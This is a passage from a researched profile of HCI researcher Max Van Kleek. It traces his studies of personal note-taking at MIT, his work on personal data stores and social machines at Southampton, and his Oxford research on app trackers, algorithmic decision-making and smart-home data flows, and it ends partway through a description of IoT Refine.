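# Max Van Kleek's career, from MIT to human-centred computing at Oxford

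## Doctoral research on personal information at MIT, to 2011

Max Van Kleek is Associate Professor of Human-Computer Interaction at the University of Oxford and a fellow of Kellogg College. He studies how people keep, understand and control information about their own lives, and builds software to help them do it. He began this work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he earned three degrees and wrote a doctoral thesis on the small pieces of information that people fail to keep track of.

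Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study and design of how people use computer systems. Researchers in the field often build a working tool, give it to people and record what they do with it, and much of Van Kleek's doctoral research followed this pattern. He studied personal information management (PIM), which covers how people capture, store, find and reuse their own information, and the tools for doing so, such as calendars, address books, to-do lists and browser bookmarks. William Jones, in *Personal Information Management*, describes one ideal of the field as always having the right information in the right place and form, complete enough for the need at hand. Dix (2024), in *The future of PIM*, observes that PIM research does filter into commercial systems over time, though the transfer is difficult.

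### Education and early posts

Max Van Kleek received a bachelor's degree from MIT in 2001, a Master of Engineering in electrical engineering and computer science in 2003, and a PhD in computer science in 2011, according to his Kellogg College staff profile, *Dr Max Van Kleek*. The profile also lists early work at MIT's AI Lab and Media Lab and at the industrial laboratories of Sun Microsystems, Nokia, IBM and PARC, but gives no dates or job titles. *Max Van Kleek, M.Eng*, a Lifeboat Foundation page from his years as a doctoral student, places the Media Lab work in his undergraduate years, when he belonged to John Maeda's Aesthetics and Computation Group and helped develop *Atmosphere*, a piece for a 2001 exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

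MIT's catalogue names one adviser for Van Kleek's doctorate, David Karger, who directed the Haystack group in the university's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. But the Lifeboat Foundation page says Karger supervised it jointly with Howard Shrobe, Rob C. Miller and mc schraefel, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton who writes her name in lower case. She co-wrote all the main papers behind the thesis, and the same page lists a Southampton affiliation for Van Kleek while he was still a student, so his connection there began well before he took a post.

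### The information scraps study

In his doctoral thesis, *Effort, memory, attention and time*, Van Kleek (2011) asks why people still lose information, forget it or keep it on paper when digital tools for storing it are everywhere. He blames the design of the tools, which make it slow to write something down, have no place for many kinds of information, and let people forget what they have already stored.

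Much of the evidence for this diagnosis comes from an interview study that he ran with Karger, schraefel and Michael Bernstein, then a fellow graduate student at MIT. *Next generation interfaces for the lost bits*, a poster from the project, noted that ethnographers had watched office workers write themselves loose notes since the 1970s. The group called such a note an information scrap, meaning a short personal note kept outside the tools designed for that kind of information. Examples include a phone number on a Post-it and a serial number that someone has e-mailed to themselves.

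*Information Scraps*, a 2008 paper by Bernstein, Van Kleek and colleagues, describes interviews with 27 knowledge workers at three information technology firms, an internet consortium and an academic laboratory. Each interview lasted about an hour and took place at the worker's desk. Without using the word "scrap", the interviewers asked about information that had never reached a proper place such as a calendar or a project folder. They then looked for it in three passes, going through the person's tools one by one, then likely locations such as the computer desktop or a "Miscellaneous" folder, and finally kinds of information such as how-to guides. Several times, a particular scrap turned up only in the last pass.

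The search produced 533 scraps. To-dos were the most common type, with 92, followed by meeting notes (44), contact details (38) and how-to guides (25). There were also many rarer types, including guitar chords, kayaking resources and a fantasy football line-up. About 13% of the scraps were the only one of their type. Most of the rare types had no dedicated application, or only ones with few users. Of the 533 scraps, 253 were on paper and 280 on computers, spread over 51 different tools. Paper notebooks held the most physical scraps and e-mail the most digital ones.

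People had no other place to put the rare types, but good software already existed for to-dos and phone numbers. They avoided it most often because it was slow to use. "If it takes three clicks to get it down, it's easier to e-mail," one finance worker told the interviewers. A manager wrote notes on Post-its, stuck them to his phone and typed them into Microsoft Outlook later, because Outlook made him choose a type, a category and a deadline before he could write anything. Other people distrusted filing itself. A recruiting officer said that anything out of sight was as good as forgotten.

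Bernstein and colleagues identified five uses for scraps from the interviews: temporary storage, thinking a problem through, long-term archiving, reminding, and storing unusual information. They also said that a better tool should take almost no effort to write in, accept any content, let people organise notes as they like, keep notes in view and be available away from the desk.

The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in their method. They saw scraps only after people had made them. Several participants were embarrassed by their own mess and may have hidden the worst of it, and the sample leaned towards people who worked in information technology. The count of rare types depends on how coders group them, although the team merged categories as aggressively as they thought defensible. The paper treats each scrap as evidence of a failure of PIM design, yet some of its own examples suggest other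 causes. One manager took notes on paper in outside meetings because it was less rude than typing.

### List-it and its two studies

The group then built List-it to meet these needs. It was a Firefox add-on that put a plain list of notes in the browser's sidebar. The user typed a note into a box at the top and saved it; there were no folders, categories or required fields. A keyword search and the list of notes appeared below the box, and the user could drag the notes into a different order. A hot key opened or hid the sidebar, and a second, smaller box let the user write a note without opening it. List-it stored notes in a local database, so they loaded quickly and worked offline. A server copied them between the user's computers when a connection was available.

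*Note to Self*, a 2009 paper by Van Kleek, Bernstein and colleagues, reported the first test of the tool, in which 42 people used it for ten days. The researchers e-mailed them two note-taking exercises a day but based the main analysis on the notes that people took unprompted. Half of those notes took ten seconds or less to write, and the median note was 29 characters long. Some were a single word, such as "scholo", which its writer explained as a reminder about a dungeon in the game *World of Warcraft*. Users never edited 75% of their notes after saving them. They also mixed things that PIM software keeps apart, such as by putting a time and a room number in what they called a to-do.

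Van Kleek and colleagues took these results as strong evidence that people need to capture information very quickly, and the timings support that. They also cited the 16 of 42 participants who were still using List-it a week later as a sign that the tool worked, which is a more generous reading because the other 26 had stopped.

The longer study followed the public release of List-it in August 2008 as free, open-source software. Coverage in *Forbes*, *The New York Times* and *Le Monde* brought in most of its first 10,000 or so users, and 16,138 people registered over two years. The researchers invited users, at installation, to share their notes and a log of their actions, and 1,514 agreed. In *Finders/Keepers*, Van Kleek, Styke and colleagues (2011) analysed data from the 420 volunteers who had used List-it for at least two weeks. Together they had written 66,151 notes and generated more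 than 21 million logged events. Van Kleek and his colleagues believed it was the largest and longest study of digital note-taking published up to then.

Four coders read a sample of 600 notes and judged the purpose of each. They could assign a role to 473; most of the rest were test notes or in languages the coders could not read. The five roles below are named as in Van Kleek's thesis. One note could have several roles, so the counts add up to more than 473.

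| Role | Typical content | Notes | Chance that the user deleted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Tasks, events, a single prompting word | 303 | 70% |
| Reference item | Passwords, recipes, addresses | 215 | 45% |
| Archive of personal value | Jokes, song lyrics, quotations | 61 | 30% |
| Place to think | Plans, drafts, open questions | 59 | 49% |
| Progress tracker | A record of something done or experienced | 43 | 41% |

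People deleted most of their reminders but kept most of what they had saved for personal reasons. This makes it hard to maintain, as a general rule, the view of most earlier researchers that notes to oneself are temporary. The coders assigned these roles by guessing what the writers intended, since nobody asked the writers. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.615 for a note's main role and 0.85 when strong secondary roles also counted, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

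What users reported sometimes differed from what they did. Web links were the second most common form of note, yet only 36% of survey respondents said they kept bookmarks in List-it at least some of the time. Their comments showed that they saw these links as things to look at later and perhaps file properly afterwards, rather than as bookmarks, and one called the tool a "halfway house".

People also differed in how they kept notes. The researchers plotted each user's two years as a timeline and sorted the timelines by eye into four styles. Packrats kept nearly everything, and their collections grew by about one note a day. Minimalists deleted notes soon after writing them, sweepers let them pile up and cleared them in batches, and revisers edited the same few notes repeatedly. Most people combined styles, and only 81 of the 207 users whom the coders placed under at least one style showed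 just one. The first three styles resemble the "filers" and "pilers" that earlier researchers had found among paper documents and e-mail, while the reviser style was new. *PIM analysis and development*, Styke's 2012 MIT master's thesis, which Karger also supervised, describes the same styles and roles, but it uses the same data and so does not independently confirm them.

It is doubtful how far these findings apply beyond List-it's own users, as Van Kleek and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone in the study used Firefox, which then had about 29% of the browser market, and had volunteered without pay. Many had read about the tool in a newspaper. The two-week threshold also excluded 1,094 of the 1,514 volunteers, and many of those must have tried List-it and found that it did not suit them. The study therefore describes in detail how committed users kept notes, but gives little indication of how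 many people would want such a tool. The researchers had also asked whether note-taking tools make people more organised, but they could not determine this from the logs without a comparison group.

The group's ambitions for the software seem to have grown. In January 2009, *MIT Professor Creates Software To Organize the Details of Everyday Life* (Schaffhauser, 2009) quoted Bernstein as saying, "I would never make the claim that we're trying to replace Post-its." Two years later the *Finders/Keepers* paper, which he did not co-write, concluded that digital tools could at last challenge pen, paper and the Post-it. The study shows people using List-it for the same purposes as paper, but it did not measure whether they used less paper.

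### Jourknow, Poyozo and Atomate

List-it worked by leaving structure out. This becomes a problem when a collection grows large, because a computer can do little with text it cannot interpret. Van Kleek designed the other three systems in his thesis to restore some structure without slowing people down.

Jourknow was a note-taking program and the oldest of the three. *Information Scraps* (Bernstein, 2008), a master's thesis on the same subject as the group's paper, presents it as one of two systems for managing scraps. Jourknow allowed a light structure inside the text of a note, and it let people retrieve notes by context, meaning the circumstances and activities at the time of writing. Someone who had forgotten the words of a note could search by what they remembered doing when they wrote it. In support of this idea, the 2008 scraps paper cites psychology research in which knowing what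 happened and when helped people to recall the rest of a memory.

Poyozo was meant to strengthen people's memory of information they had seen but might not have thought to write down. It visualised all of a person's past information activities so that they could look back over them.

Atomate, the project furthest from note-taking, addressed the flood of new information by letting people set rules in advance for what the software should do when something arrived. *Atomate It!* (Van Kleek, Moore and colleagues, 2010) started from the observation that social networks and life-tracking sites were already publishing feeds, which are lists of updates that programs can read. A feed of someone's whereabouts can serve as a sensor. Atomate used such feeds to maintain a model of the people, places and events in the user's life, which it stored in a database inside the user's browser. Whenever the model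 changed, Atomate carried out any of the user's rules that the change had triggered.

The paper's first example is a woman called Xaria, who forgets to put the rubbish out on Tuesdays. An ordinary calendar alarm is no use to her, because she sometimes works late and it would go off at the office or on the drive home. In Atomate she builds a rule by choosing from menus:

1. She picks the action "alert me", which sends a text message and a notification on her computer.
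2. She picks "whenever" instead of "next time", so that the rule repeats.
3. She states the condition in three parts: "my current location", "is", "Home".
4. She limits the rule to Tuesdays from 5 pm.
5. She types the message "Trash day!"

While she does this, Atomate displays the rule as an English sentence so that she can check it, and offers only choices that lead to a valid rule. After she saves it, Atomate keeps polling her location feed. When the feed shows that she is at home, Atomate updates her location in the model and sends the alert because the rule's conditions now hold. The rule runs when her location changes, so she gets one reminder when she arrives rather than repeated reminders all evening.

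To see whether other people could do the same, the researchers asked online volunteers to watch a two-minute video and then write nine rules of increasing difficulty. Thirty-three people began and 26 finished, 14 of whom had some programming experience. More than 75% of answers were correct on each of the first six rules, and more than 85% on most of them. Participants had more trouble with the last three. One called for an alert about e-mails from a particular colleague with a particular word in the subject line, and many participants gave only one of the two conditions, which produces a rule that works but fires too often. Overall, 65% of participants found the rules easy to create and 35% found them difficult. On average, they rated how useful Atomate would be to them at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

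These figures show that people with little training, about half of them non-programmers, could express fairly precise instructions through menus, but not that anyone would benefit from the result. The participants worked with made-up data and never used their rules in daily life, so the usefulness score reflects only their expectations. *Mixing the reactive with the personal* (Van Kleek, André and colleagues, 2010) also presented Atomate, in a book on programming tools for ordinary web users. Connecting Atomate to a new source of data still took some technical skill. Most websites published feeds for human readers, which mixed facts with formatting, so users often had to clean a feed with another program before matching each field to Atomate's model by hand. Van Kleek and colleagues expected casual users not to bother, and planned an online library where enthusiasts could share the connections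 they had made.

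## Personal data stores and social machines at Southampton, 2011 to 2015

Atomate stored its model of the user's life in the user's browser, but most of the facts in it came from websites that companies ran. After his doctorate, Van Kleek worked at the University of Southampton, where he and his colleagues asked whether people could keep such data themselves and still share it with others.

### The move to Southampton

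It is not clear exactly when Van Kleek started at Southampton. He received his doctorate in 2011, and a manuscript for a 2012 conference gives his address as Electronics and Computer Science at Southampton. Later papers list him in the university's Web and Internet Science group but do not give his job title.

He already knew some of his new colleagues. The University of Oxford's *Max Van Kleek : Publications* lists a joint MIT and Southampton technical report from 2007, which he wrote with schraefel, Daniel Smith and others. Smith became a regular co-author. In the same list, Van Kleek publishes with Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist, from 2012, and with Kieron O'Hara of Southampton and Dave Murray-Rust of Edinburgh from 2014. His first listed papers with Nigel Shadbolt, who led much of the work described below, are dated 2010. That date is doubtful because the list enters one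 paper under both 2010 and 2015.

### WebBox

In 2012, people mostly shared bookmarks, photographs and short messages through companies such as Facebook and Twitter, which controlled how this material was stored and shown. In *WebBox*, Smith, Van Kleek and colleagues (2012) set out to show that people could share without relying on such a company. Their co-authors included schraefel, Hall, Shadbolt and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web.

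Each person would have a WebBox, which combined a data store with a web server. It could run on the person's own computer or on space rented from a hosting company. Van Kleek and his co-authors expected most boxes to sit on an internet server, as e-mail accounts do, because a home computer is not always online. Applications would run on the user's own devices and send queries and updates to the box in a standard language. Since the data stayed in the box, several applications could use the same records, and a person could drop one application without losing any data.

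Suppose that a woman wants to share a blog post with a friend:

1. Her blogging application writes the post into her WebBox, which gives it a web address.
2. She chooses who may see the post, and the application adds those people to its access list.
3. Her WebBox sends her friend's WebBox a one-line statement that the post at this address is addressed to him. The post itself stays where it is.
4. His WebBox checks who sent the statement, using a cryptographic key tied to her online identity. If he wants the post, his box fetches it and keeps a copy.
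5. If he subscribes to the post, her box sends the notice again whenever she edits it, and his box fetches the new version.

An application can then build a news feed from the latest items the user's own box has received, without a central site. The paper also describes a program that could answer meeting requests by checking the user's private calendar and replying only "busy".

The WebBox paper acknowledges several gaps. An application on a company's server could leak private data, and WebBox could not yet limit what each application saw. A hosting company could read whatever the user had not encrypted. WebBox also kept no record of earlier versions when several people edited the same item.

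Popular items were another problem, because an item with a thousand subscribers needs a thousand notices each time it changes, and the subscribers' boxes then send up to a thousand requests back. Smith and colleagues replied that the average Facebook user had only 130 friends, and suggested relaying updates from box to box for larger audiences. They built a prototype and explained how to write a social application for it, but they reported no load tests or user trials, so their answer is plausible but untested. WebBox was not widely adopted, although Solid, a later web standard, has a similar aim.

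### The case for personal data stores

WebBox was one of several personal data stores under development at the time. A personal data store is storage that a person controls and that applications may read or write only with permission. In a 2014 book chapter, *The Future of Social is Personal*, Van Kleek and O'Hara made the political case for these stores. They argued that platforms force people to choose between taking part and keeping their privacy, and then treat a click on "accept" as informed consent. They compared this to claiming that a fox consents to the hunt when it tunnels under the boundary fence.

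They did not think giving people legal ownership of their data would solve the problem. If customers owned the data about their activity in an online bookshop, the shop would have no reason to record it, and nobody would get recommendations from it. They were more interested in rules on how organisations use data, and in giving the people it describes more say. They also wanted a broader definition of personal data than the legal one, which covers only data about an identifiable individual. For example, people's holiday photographs matter to them even when they aren't pictured.

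Van Kleek and O'Hara called data stores an important but partial response. They listed six challenges: keeping data for long periods, making it manageable for ordinary people, rethinking the rules on third-party access, meeting international standards, building in privacy technology, and coping with changing social norms. At least half of these are legal or social problems, which a better data store cannot solve alone.

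### Social machines and SOCIAM

The other main subject of these years was the social machine, a system in which people and computers carry out a large-scale task together. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers write and correct the articles while software stores each version and shows the changes to other editors. In a 1999 book, Berners-Lee described social machines as "processes in which people do the creative work and the machine does the administration".

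The term "social machine" covers a great many systems. Shadbolt, Smith, Van Kleek and three co-authors began to sort them in *Towards a classification framework for social machines* (2013). They observed that such systems blur the line between what software computes and what people supply from their own thinking and experience, and that people take part for different reasons, including money, charity and fun.

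Both points help to describe Galaxy Zoo, a website where unpaid volunteers sort pictures of galaxies by shape, while the software hands out the pictures and combines the answers. A commercial site could divide the work in the same way but attract people who want the money, so a useful classification has to record motives as well as tasks. Other Southampton researchers published a much more detailed taxonomy in 2014, with 33 dimensions and 106 characteristics.

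Much of this research belonged to SOCIAM, a project on the theory and practice of social machines at Southampton, Oxford and Edinburgh. According to SOCIAM's *About* page, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder, gave it £6 million, and other partners also contributed. The University of Oxford's *SOCIAM* page describes a five-year programme from 2012 to 2017, but according to SOCIAM's *Research* page, the funding lasted until 2018. The Oxford page probably records the original plan, because it describes researchers who "have embarked on" the programme.

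*SOCIAM*'s aim was to understand why some social machines succeed and to help people design new ones. The University of Southampton's project page lists four tasks: finding out how large groups can solve problems together online, giving them access to data, making social machines accountable, and designing the interactions between people, machines and data. The researchers also planned an observatory to track existing social machines, and trials in health, transport, policing and city data.

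Van Kleek worked on SOCIAM as a researcher, not an investigator. Shadbolt led the project, and its website lists Berners-Lee, Hall, David De Roure, Luc Moreau, Peter Buneman and Dave Robertson as co-investigators, but not schraefel. Some descriptions call Van Kleek a core postdoctoral researcher, and others say he was responsible for the interaction theme. Both may be right, since a postdoctoral researcher can run part of a large project. In its later years SOCIAM also supported his Oxford studies of app tracking. Shadbolt, O'Hara, De Roure and Hall summed up the project in a 2019 book.

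### Data stores as building blocks

Van Kleek, Smith and colleagues (2015) connected personal data stores with social machines in *Social Personal Data Stores*. A company that runs a social platform can change its features whenever it likes, and users have little choice but to accept the changes. Van Kleek and his colleagues proposed that people's data stores should exchange information directly, so that a social machine could work without a central company. They called the stores the "nuclei" of such machines.

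To find out what this would require, they held a brainstorming session with two experts on personal data systems and one on social machines. The session produced twelve requirements, six of which no existing project met, and they chose two of those six to work on. Three experts are a narrow basis for deciding what the public needs, but the two requirements address weaknesses in earlier systems.

One requirement was that different applications should be able to exchange data. Developers usually agree on a common format in advance, which makes it hard to add anything new. The group's data store, INDX, used translation rules instead. In a demonstration, its microblogging application, TIMON, exchanged posts with CIMBA, a separate program that stored its data differently. Each rule worked in only one direction, so the exchange required two rules.

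The other requirement was that one person could have several identities. Most earlier systems assumed a single profile, and one of them, Mydex, aimed to certify that people were who they claimed to be. INDX let users create as many identities as they liked and gave each its own address on Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Tor also made servers at home easier to reach. Internet providers often change a household's internet address, and most home routers block incoming connections, but a Tor address stays the same and works behind most routers.

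The paper overstates the protection this gives. It says Tor makes profiling from connections impossible, but later describes its defences as rudimentary compared with the methods companies use. Someone who writes to the same friends in the same style under two names could still be recognised as the same person.

Van Kleek and colleagues were more open about other obstacles. Companies make money from personal data, so they have a strong incentive to keep collecting it. People used to free services would have to contribute computing power and network capacity. There was no established way to tell whether an application could be trusted with the private data in a store, so the researchers suggested that a community of volunteers might audit the code. They had not yet settled whether their methods of avoiding tracking were legal or ethical in every setting. They also admitted that they had guessed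 how much control people would want over TIMON, and INDX still needed work to be useful and usable.

### Why people lie online

The case for several identities rested partly on a survey by much the same group. In *Self Curation, Social Partitioning, Escaping from Prejudice and Harassment*, Van Kleek, Smith and colleagues (2015) asked people whether and why they lied, used pseudonyms or invented characters online. They recruited at a comics convention and a web festival in London and through social media, where Hall and a YouTuber with 191,000 Twitter followers promoted the survey. They received 500 responses, although many people skipped questions.

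Of the 387 respondents who rated how often they lied on social media, 85% chose one of the two lowest points on a five-point scale. Only 134 answered the open question about lying, and a quarter of those said they did not lie. The most common reason for lying, given in 35 answers, was to seem more attractive or interesting. The second was privacy, which often meant giving a false age or name to a website that did not need the real one. Nine people played things down, for example by hiding an illness from employers or friends. One woman posed as a man on YouTube because she expected opponents to use her gender against her in debates. Two answers described tricking people for gain.

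Pseudonyms were much more common. About 70% of the 286 people who answered that question had used one, most often to keep parts of their lives separate. Others wanted friends to find them under the same name on several sites, or enjoyed having a pseudonym. One respondent denied having anything to hide.

Van Kleek and colleagues concluded that lying may be essential to a humane online society. The answers show that people often give false information to protect themselves, and that a rule requiring real names would harm some of them. But the answers cannot show that most online lies are harmless, because respondents were describing their own lies, and people who deceive others for money are unlikely to say so in a survey. The researchers did not ask the people who had been lied to. The sample was also very young, with 91% of those who gave an age between 18 and 25. The researchers acknowledged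 the problems of self-reporting and the narrow sample, and said they had not tried to measure how common each kind of lie was.

### Software that lies for its users

The follow-up, *Computationally Mediated Pro-Social Deception* (2016), examined whether software should help people with pro-social deception. Van Kleek, Murray-Rust and colleagues invented five tools and interviewed 15 people about them. By then Van Kleek and Shadbolt both gave Oxford addresses, but SOCIAM still funded the work.

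| Imagined tool | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Social Steganography | Show a message's real meaning to trusted friends and an innocent version to everyone else |
| lieCal | Fill a calendar with false appointments and post evidence for them |
| lieTinerary | Schedule posts about a trip or event that the user did not attend |
| lieMoves | Send apps a false or blurred location |
| lieMapper | Predict who would hear a piece of information as it spread among friends |

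The interviewers asked whether people would use each tool, and whether they would behave differently online if their friends did. Eleven of the 15 objected to deliberately deceiving friends, but many saw nothing wrong with deceiving companies. One former teacher wanted lieMoves right away: "I wouldn't be lying to anyone, I would be lying to Google." Others defended small lies to people as a kindness, or as a way for junior staff to refuse a meeting without confronting someone senior.

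People also raised practical objections. One said she could lose her job because false meetings in a work calendar would not match the hours charged to projects. A recent graduate disliked the idea of a calendar that would remind him of every lie he had told. Several already used simpler methods, such as leaving things out or sending a private message.

These interviews are better evidence of the moral distinctions people draw than of what they would do. The tools did not exist, most of the participants were students, and the researchers recruited them through social media and personal connections. The distinction between friends and companies is also less clear than some participants suggested, because a false location sent to a platform may also reach friends who use that platform.

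Van Kleek and colleagues concluded that companies wanting accurate data should ask for less of it, explain why they need it and let people present themselves differently in different settings. They also suggested that a calendar could fill itself with false appointments by default, leaving the user to replace them with real ones. Anyone caught with a false entry could then say they had forgotten to correct it. But they recognised that if many people used such tools, everyone would have less reason to trust the data.

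## Oxford research on tracking, algorithmic decisions and smart homes, 2015 to 2020

Some of the people Van Kleek interviewed about deceptive software were happy to lie to Google. But people cannot mislead or avoid a company they have never heard of, and most phone users did not know which companies received their data. At the University of Oxford, Van Kleek and his colleagues built tools that showed users which companies these were. They also studied the computer models that organisations use to make decisions about people.

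### The Oxford post

Van Kleek had moved to Oxford by 2016, when he gave an Oxford address in his paper on deceptive software. His university profiles do not date the move or his appointment as associate professor. He probably held the post by September 2020, when Zhao (2020) called him "Prof." in the news item *ReEnTrust and APGDA Webinar on Algorithms and Trust*.

The post is in the Department of Computer Science. According to his department profile, he teaches interaction design, usability and the design of secure systems in the Software Engineering Programme. His Oxford Martin School page adds modules on machine learning, ethics, and law and computing. He holds the post jointly with a fellowship on the governing body of Kellogg College, which also lists him as a visiting researcher in his old group at Southampton.

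Besides his SOCIAM funding, Van Kleek had money from PETRAS, the UK research centre on the cybersecurity of connected devices, for a project called Respectful Things in Private Spaces (ReTiPS). Kellogg College describes him as the project's leader. According to his department profile, he led it "as Co-Investigator", a title that usually implies someone else was formally in charge. He later became Oxford's lead co-investigator for PETRAS 2, the national centre that followed.

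Four younger researchers worked with Van Kleek on much of this research. Reuben Binns came to Oxford as a postdoctoral researcher in 2015, worked on AI at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, from 2018, and returned to Oxford as an associate professor in October 2020. Ulrik Lyngs and William Seymour were doctoral students. Lyngs, who finished in 2019, studied how design can help people control their use of phones and laptops, and Van Kleek co-wrote his review of tools that help people do this. Michael Veale, at University College London, worked on the regulation of algorithms.

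### Tracing data from apps

A third-party tracker is code from an outside company, placed in an app or website, that collects data about its users. Permission prompts on phones listed the kinds of data an app could use, such as the user's location, but not the companies that would receive it.

In *Better the Devil You Know* (2017), Van Kleek, Liccardi and colleagues traced these companies by intercepting data from the 50 most popular apps in the Apple and Google stores. They connected a phone to the internet through a computer that recorded all the phone's traffic, then spent ten minutes with each app, trying to use every function at least once. Software searched the recordings for four kinds of data: the phone's identity, its technical characteristics, its location, and personal details about the user. The researchers also looked up who owned each address that received data, and wrote a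 profile of each company from public sources.

They used the results to test whether people would choose apps differently if they could see these flows. Thirty people completed the experiment. Each chose between two apps 25 times, with five pairs shown in each of five displays. The apps had invented names, but their data flows came from real apps. The researchers described the two apps in each pair as equally good and equally well rated.

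| Display | What it showed | Disagreement between participants | Average time per choice | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Android's standard list of the data an app may use | 60% | 35 seconds | 0.27 |
| Permissions and purposes | The same list, with reasons | 30% | 48 seconds | 0.62 |
| Data Leaks | The web addresses receiving each kind of data | 4% | 53 seconds | 0.70 |
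| Data Controller Indicator | The companies receiving it, with background and likely purposes | 9% | 57 seconds | 0.78 |
| Personalised indicator | The same, compared with apps the person already used | 21% | 70 seconds | 0.74 |

The confidence scores are on a normalised scale, and the differences between the last three are too small to be reliable. With those three displays, people were also much more likely to pick the app that sent data to fewer organisations. With the standard list, many said the apps looked the same and chose at random or by name.

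Van Kleek and colleagues treated the greater agreement as a sign of better-informed choices, but participants may also have agreed more because they followed an easy rule, counting companies. They mentioned the number of companies more often than any other factor, while a company's size, age or type had no measurable effect on what they chose. Counting is a crude way to judge privacy, because one large company that combines data from many apps may learn more than several small ones.

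Participants liked the personalised display best. The paper gives the number who preferred it as 16 in one place and 15 in another; 15 is probably right, because it brings the total to 30. However, several participants noticed that the display made an app that sent data only to Google look harmless to anyone whose other apps already did so. One feared a "ratcheting up effect", in which each loss of privacy would make the next seem acceptable.

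### Trackers in nearly a million apps

Recording traffic was too slow for a survey of a whole app store because someone had to use each app. For *Third Party Tracking in the Mobile Ecosystem*, Binns, Lyngs, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) instead downloaded 959,426 free apps from the US and UK versions of Google's Play Store, unpacked them, and searched their code for web addresses. They compared these with lists of addresses belonging to known tracking companies and worked out which larger companies owned the trackers.

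About 90% of the apps contained at least one tracker address. The median app had ten, belonging to five companies, and 17% of apps had addresses from more than ten companies. Addresses owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, appeared in 88% of apps. Facebook's appeared in 43%, Twitter's in 34% and Verizon's in 26%.

News apps and apps for families and children had the most trackers, with a median of seven companies each. Binns and colleagues pointed out that these were the kinds of apps where European regulators most wanted to limit tracking. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to take effect, called for special protection when companies use children's data for marketing. The researchers suggested that regulators investigate the most common trackers rather than check apps one by one, which makes sense when one company's code is in hundreds of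 thousands of apps.

The method could not show whether an app contacted the addresses in its code, or what it sent. Some addresses may have served a feature that users wanted, as in apps that combine several social networks. The lists of trackers were incomplete, so the survey must have missed some. Binns and colleagues explained these limits but overlooked them when they concluded that around 100,000 apps "send data" to trackers in more than one jurisdiction, since the code shows only that those apps could do so.

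### How public bodies use algorithms

Trackers build profiles that companies can use for credit scoring as well as advertising. Governments use models trained on past records, for example to choose which tax returns to investigate. Van Kleek worked on two studies of algorithmic decisions like these, both published in 2018.

*Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (Veale, Van Kleek and Binns, 2018) drew on interviews with 27 people who built, bought or managed algorithmic models for public bodies in five countries. The interviews took place in late 2016 and covered areas including policing, taxation, justice and child protection. The researchers withheld the countries' names to protect the interviewees, but said that the United States was not one of them.

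Many of the problems people described came from the data. One police force had looked into car washes after a tip-off about human trafficking. Since it had few other recorded cases, its model then predicted trafficking at car washes. Another model showed a pattern of children going missing at 10 pm, because one mother called the police whenever her child was out after that time. In a third case, officers went where the model predicted crime, crime moved elsewhere as a result, and the model's accuracy collapsed within weeks.

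Model performance was also hard to explain. A police modeller who predicted road accidents had 40 million records, almost none of which involved a crash. The model therefore looked nearly 100% accurate, which impressed senior managers, but only one in five of its warnings was right.

The interviewees had thought about fairness more than critics often assumed. Some tax agencies chose simpler models so that colleagues could understand them. A modeller at a justice ministry refused to use race to predict reoffending, although an outside academic had recommended using it. The model learned from convictions, and some groups might be convicted more often for reasons unrelated to how often they offended.

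Staff did not always follow the computer's recommendations either. Helicopter pilots resented directions from a model, while motorcycle police enjoyed being sent from one likely offender to the next. Veale and colleagues concluded that fairness tools designed in laboratories would fail unless their makers studied such workplaces. Many of those tools were built on the assumption that data would stay the same over time, or that an organisation would know the race or sex of everyone it assessed.

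The interviews support that conclusion well, but they are weaker evidence of how common good practice was. The researchers found interviewees through news reports, official documents and recommendations, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually careful. One interviewer took notes by hand because public bodies often forbid recording. Most interviewees built or ran the systems, so their accounts of front-line staff were second-hand, and the researchers did not interview the people affected by the decisions.

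### Explaining decisions to the people affected

The second study looked at those people. The GDPR requires organisations to give them "meaningful information about the logic" of certain automated decisions, without specifying what an explanation should look like. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four kinds:

- **Input influence** listed how strongly each fact counted for or against the person.
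- **Sensitivity** stated what would have had to be different for the result to change, such as a higher income.
- **Case-based** described a similar person in the model's data.
- **Demographic** gave results for people of the same age, sex, income or occupation.

In one invented case, an insurer denies a driver called Sarah its cheapest premium. The case-based explanation describes Claire, an earlier customer with a similar driving record who had an accident the following year.

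Nineteen people came to the laboratory and talked through 15 cases, which also involved loans, promotions, frozen bank accounts and overbooked flights. Several objected to any judgement based on statistics about other people, and one of them supplied the paper's title. Others were content if the reasons seemed relevant. They particularly valued explanations the person could act on. One participant approved of a refusal because it specified how much more income the applicant needed, while another complained that demographic explanations gave "no information you can do anything with".

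In the first of two online experiments that followed, 325 people each saw 12 cases, with either the same kind of explanation every time or none. The kind of explanation made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the second, 65 people saw all four kinds applied to the same refusal of a loan or cheap insurance, and the kind did affect how fair they thought it was. Case-based explanations made the decision seem least fair, especially compared with sensitivity explanations.

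Binns and colleagues suggested that people stop noticing an explanation when they see the same kind repeatedly. They concluded that there may be no single best way to explain a decision. The first experiment is probably the better guide for an applicant who deals with one lender, though someone who applies to several may well compare the lenders' reasons.

All the cases were imaginary refusals, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from working models. Participants had no money at stake and could not appeal. The study measured whether decisions seemed fair, not whether they were. The researchers recognised that a style of explanation could make a decision seem more just by exploiting people's biases.

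### IoT Refine and respectful devices

Smart speakers, televisions and other connected devices brought the tracking problem into the home. Van Kleek's team on ReTiPS aimed to help people understand and control what such devices perceive and share, which was one meaning of "respectful". The titles of two related papers in the University of Oxford's list of his publications suggest another: a 2018 paper proposed adding "social intelligence" to smart devices, and a 2019 paper described a respectful voice assistant.

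Van Kleek, Seymour and colleagues (2019), in *IoT Refine*, worked on the first meaning. They borrowed the idea from energy monitors that show how much electricity each appliance uses. IoT Refine did the same for data, in four steps:

1. It watched all the traffic that passed through the home's internet router, without blocking any of it.
2. For each packet of data, it recorded the time, size, device and destination, but not the contents.
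3. It looked up which organisation owned the destination address and where the address was.
4. It updated a screen showing how much data each device had exchanged with each company, a map of destinations, and a chart of the countries whose laws might apply.

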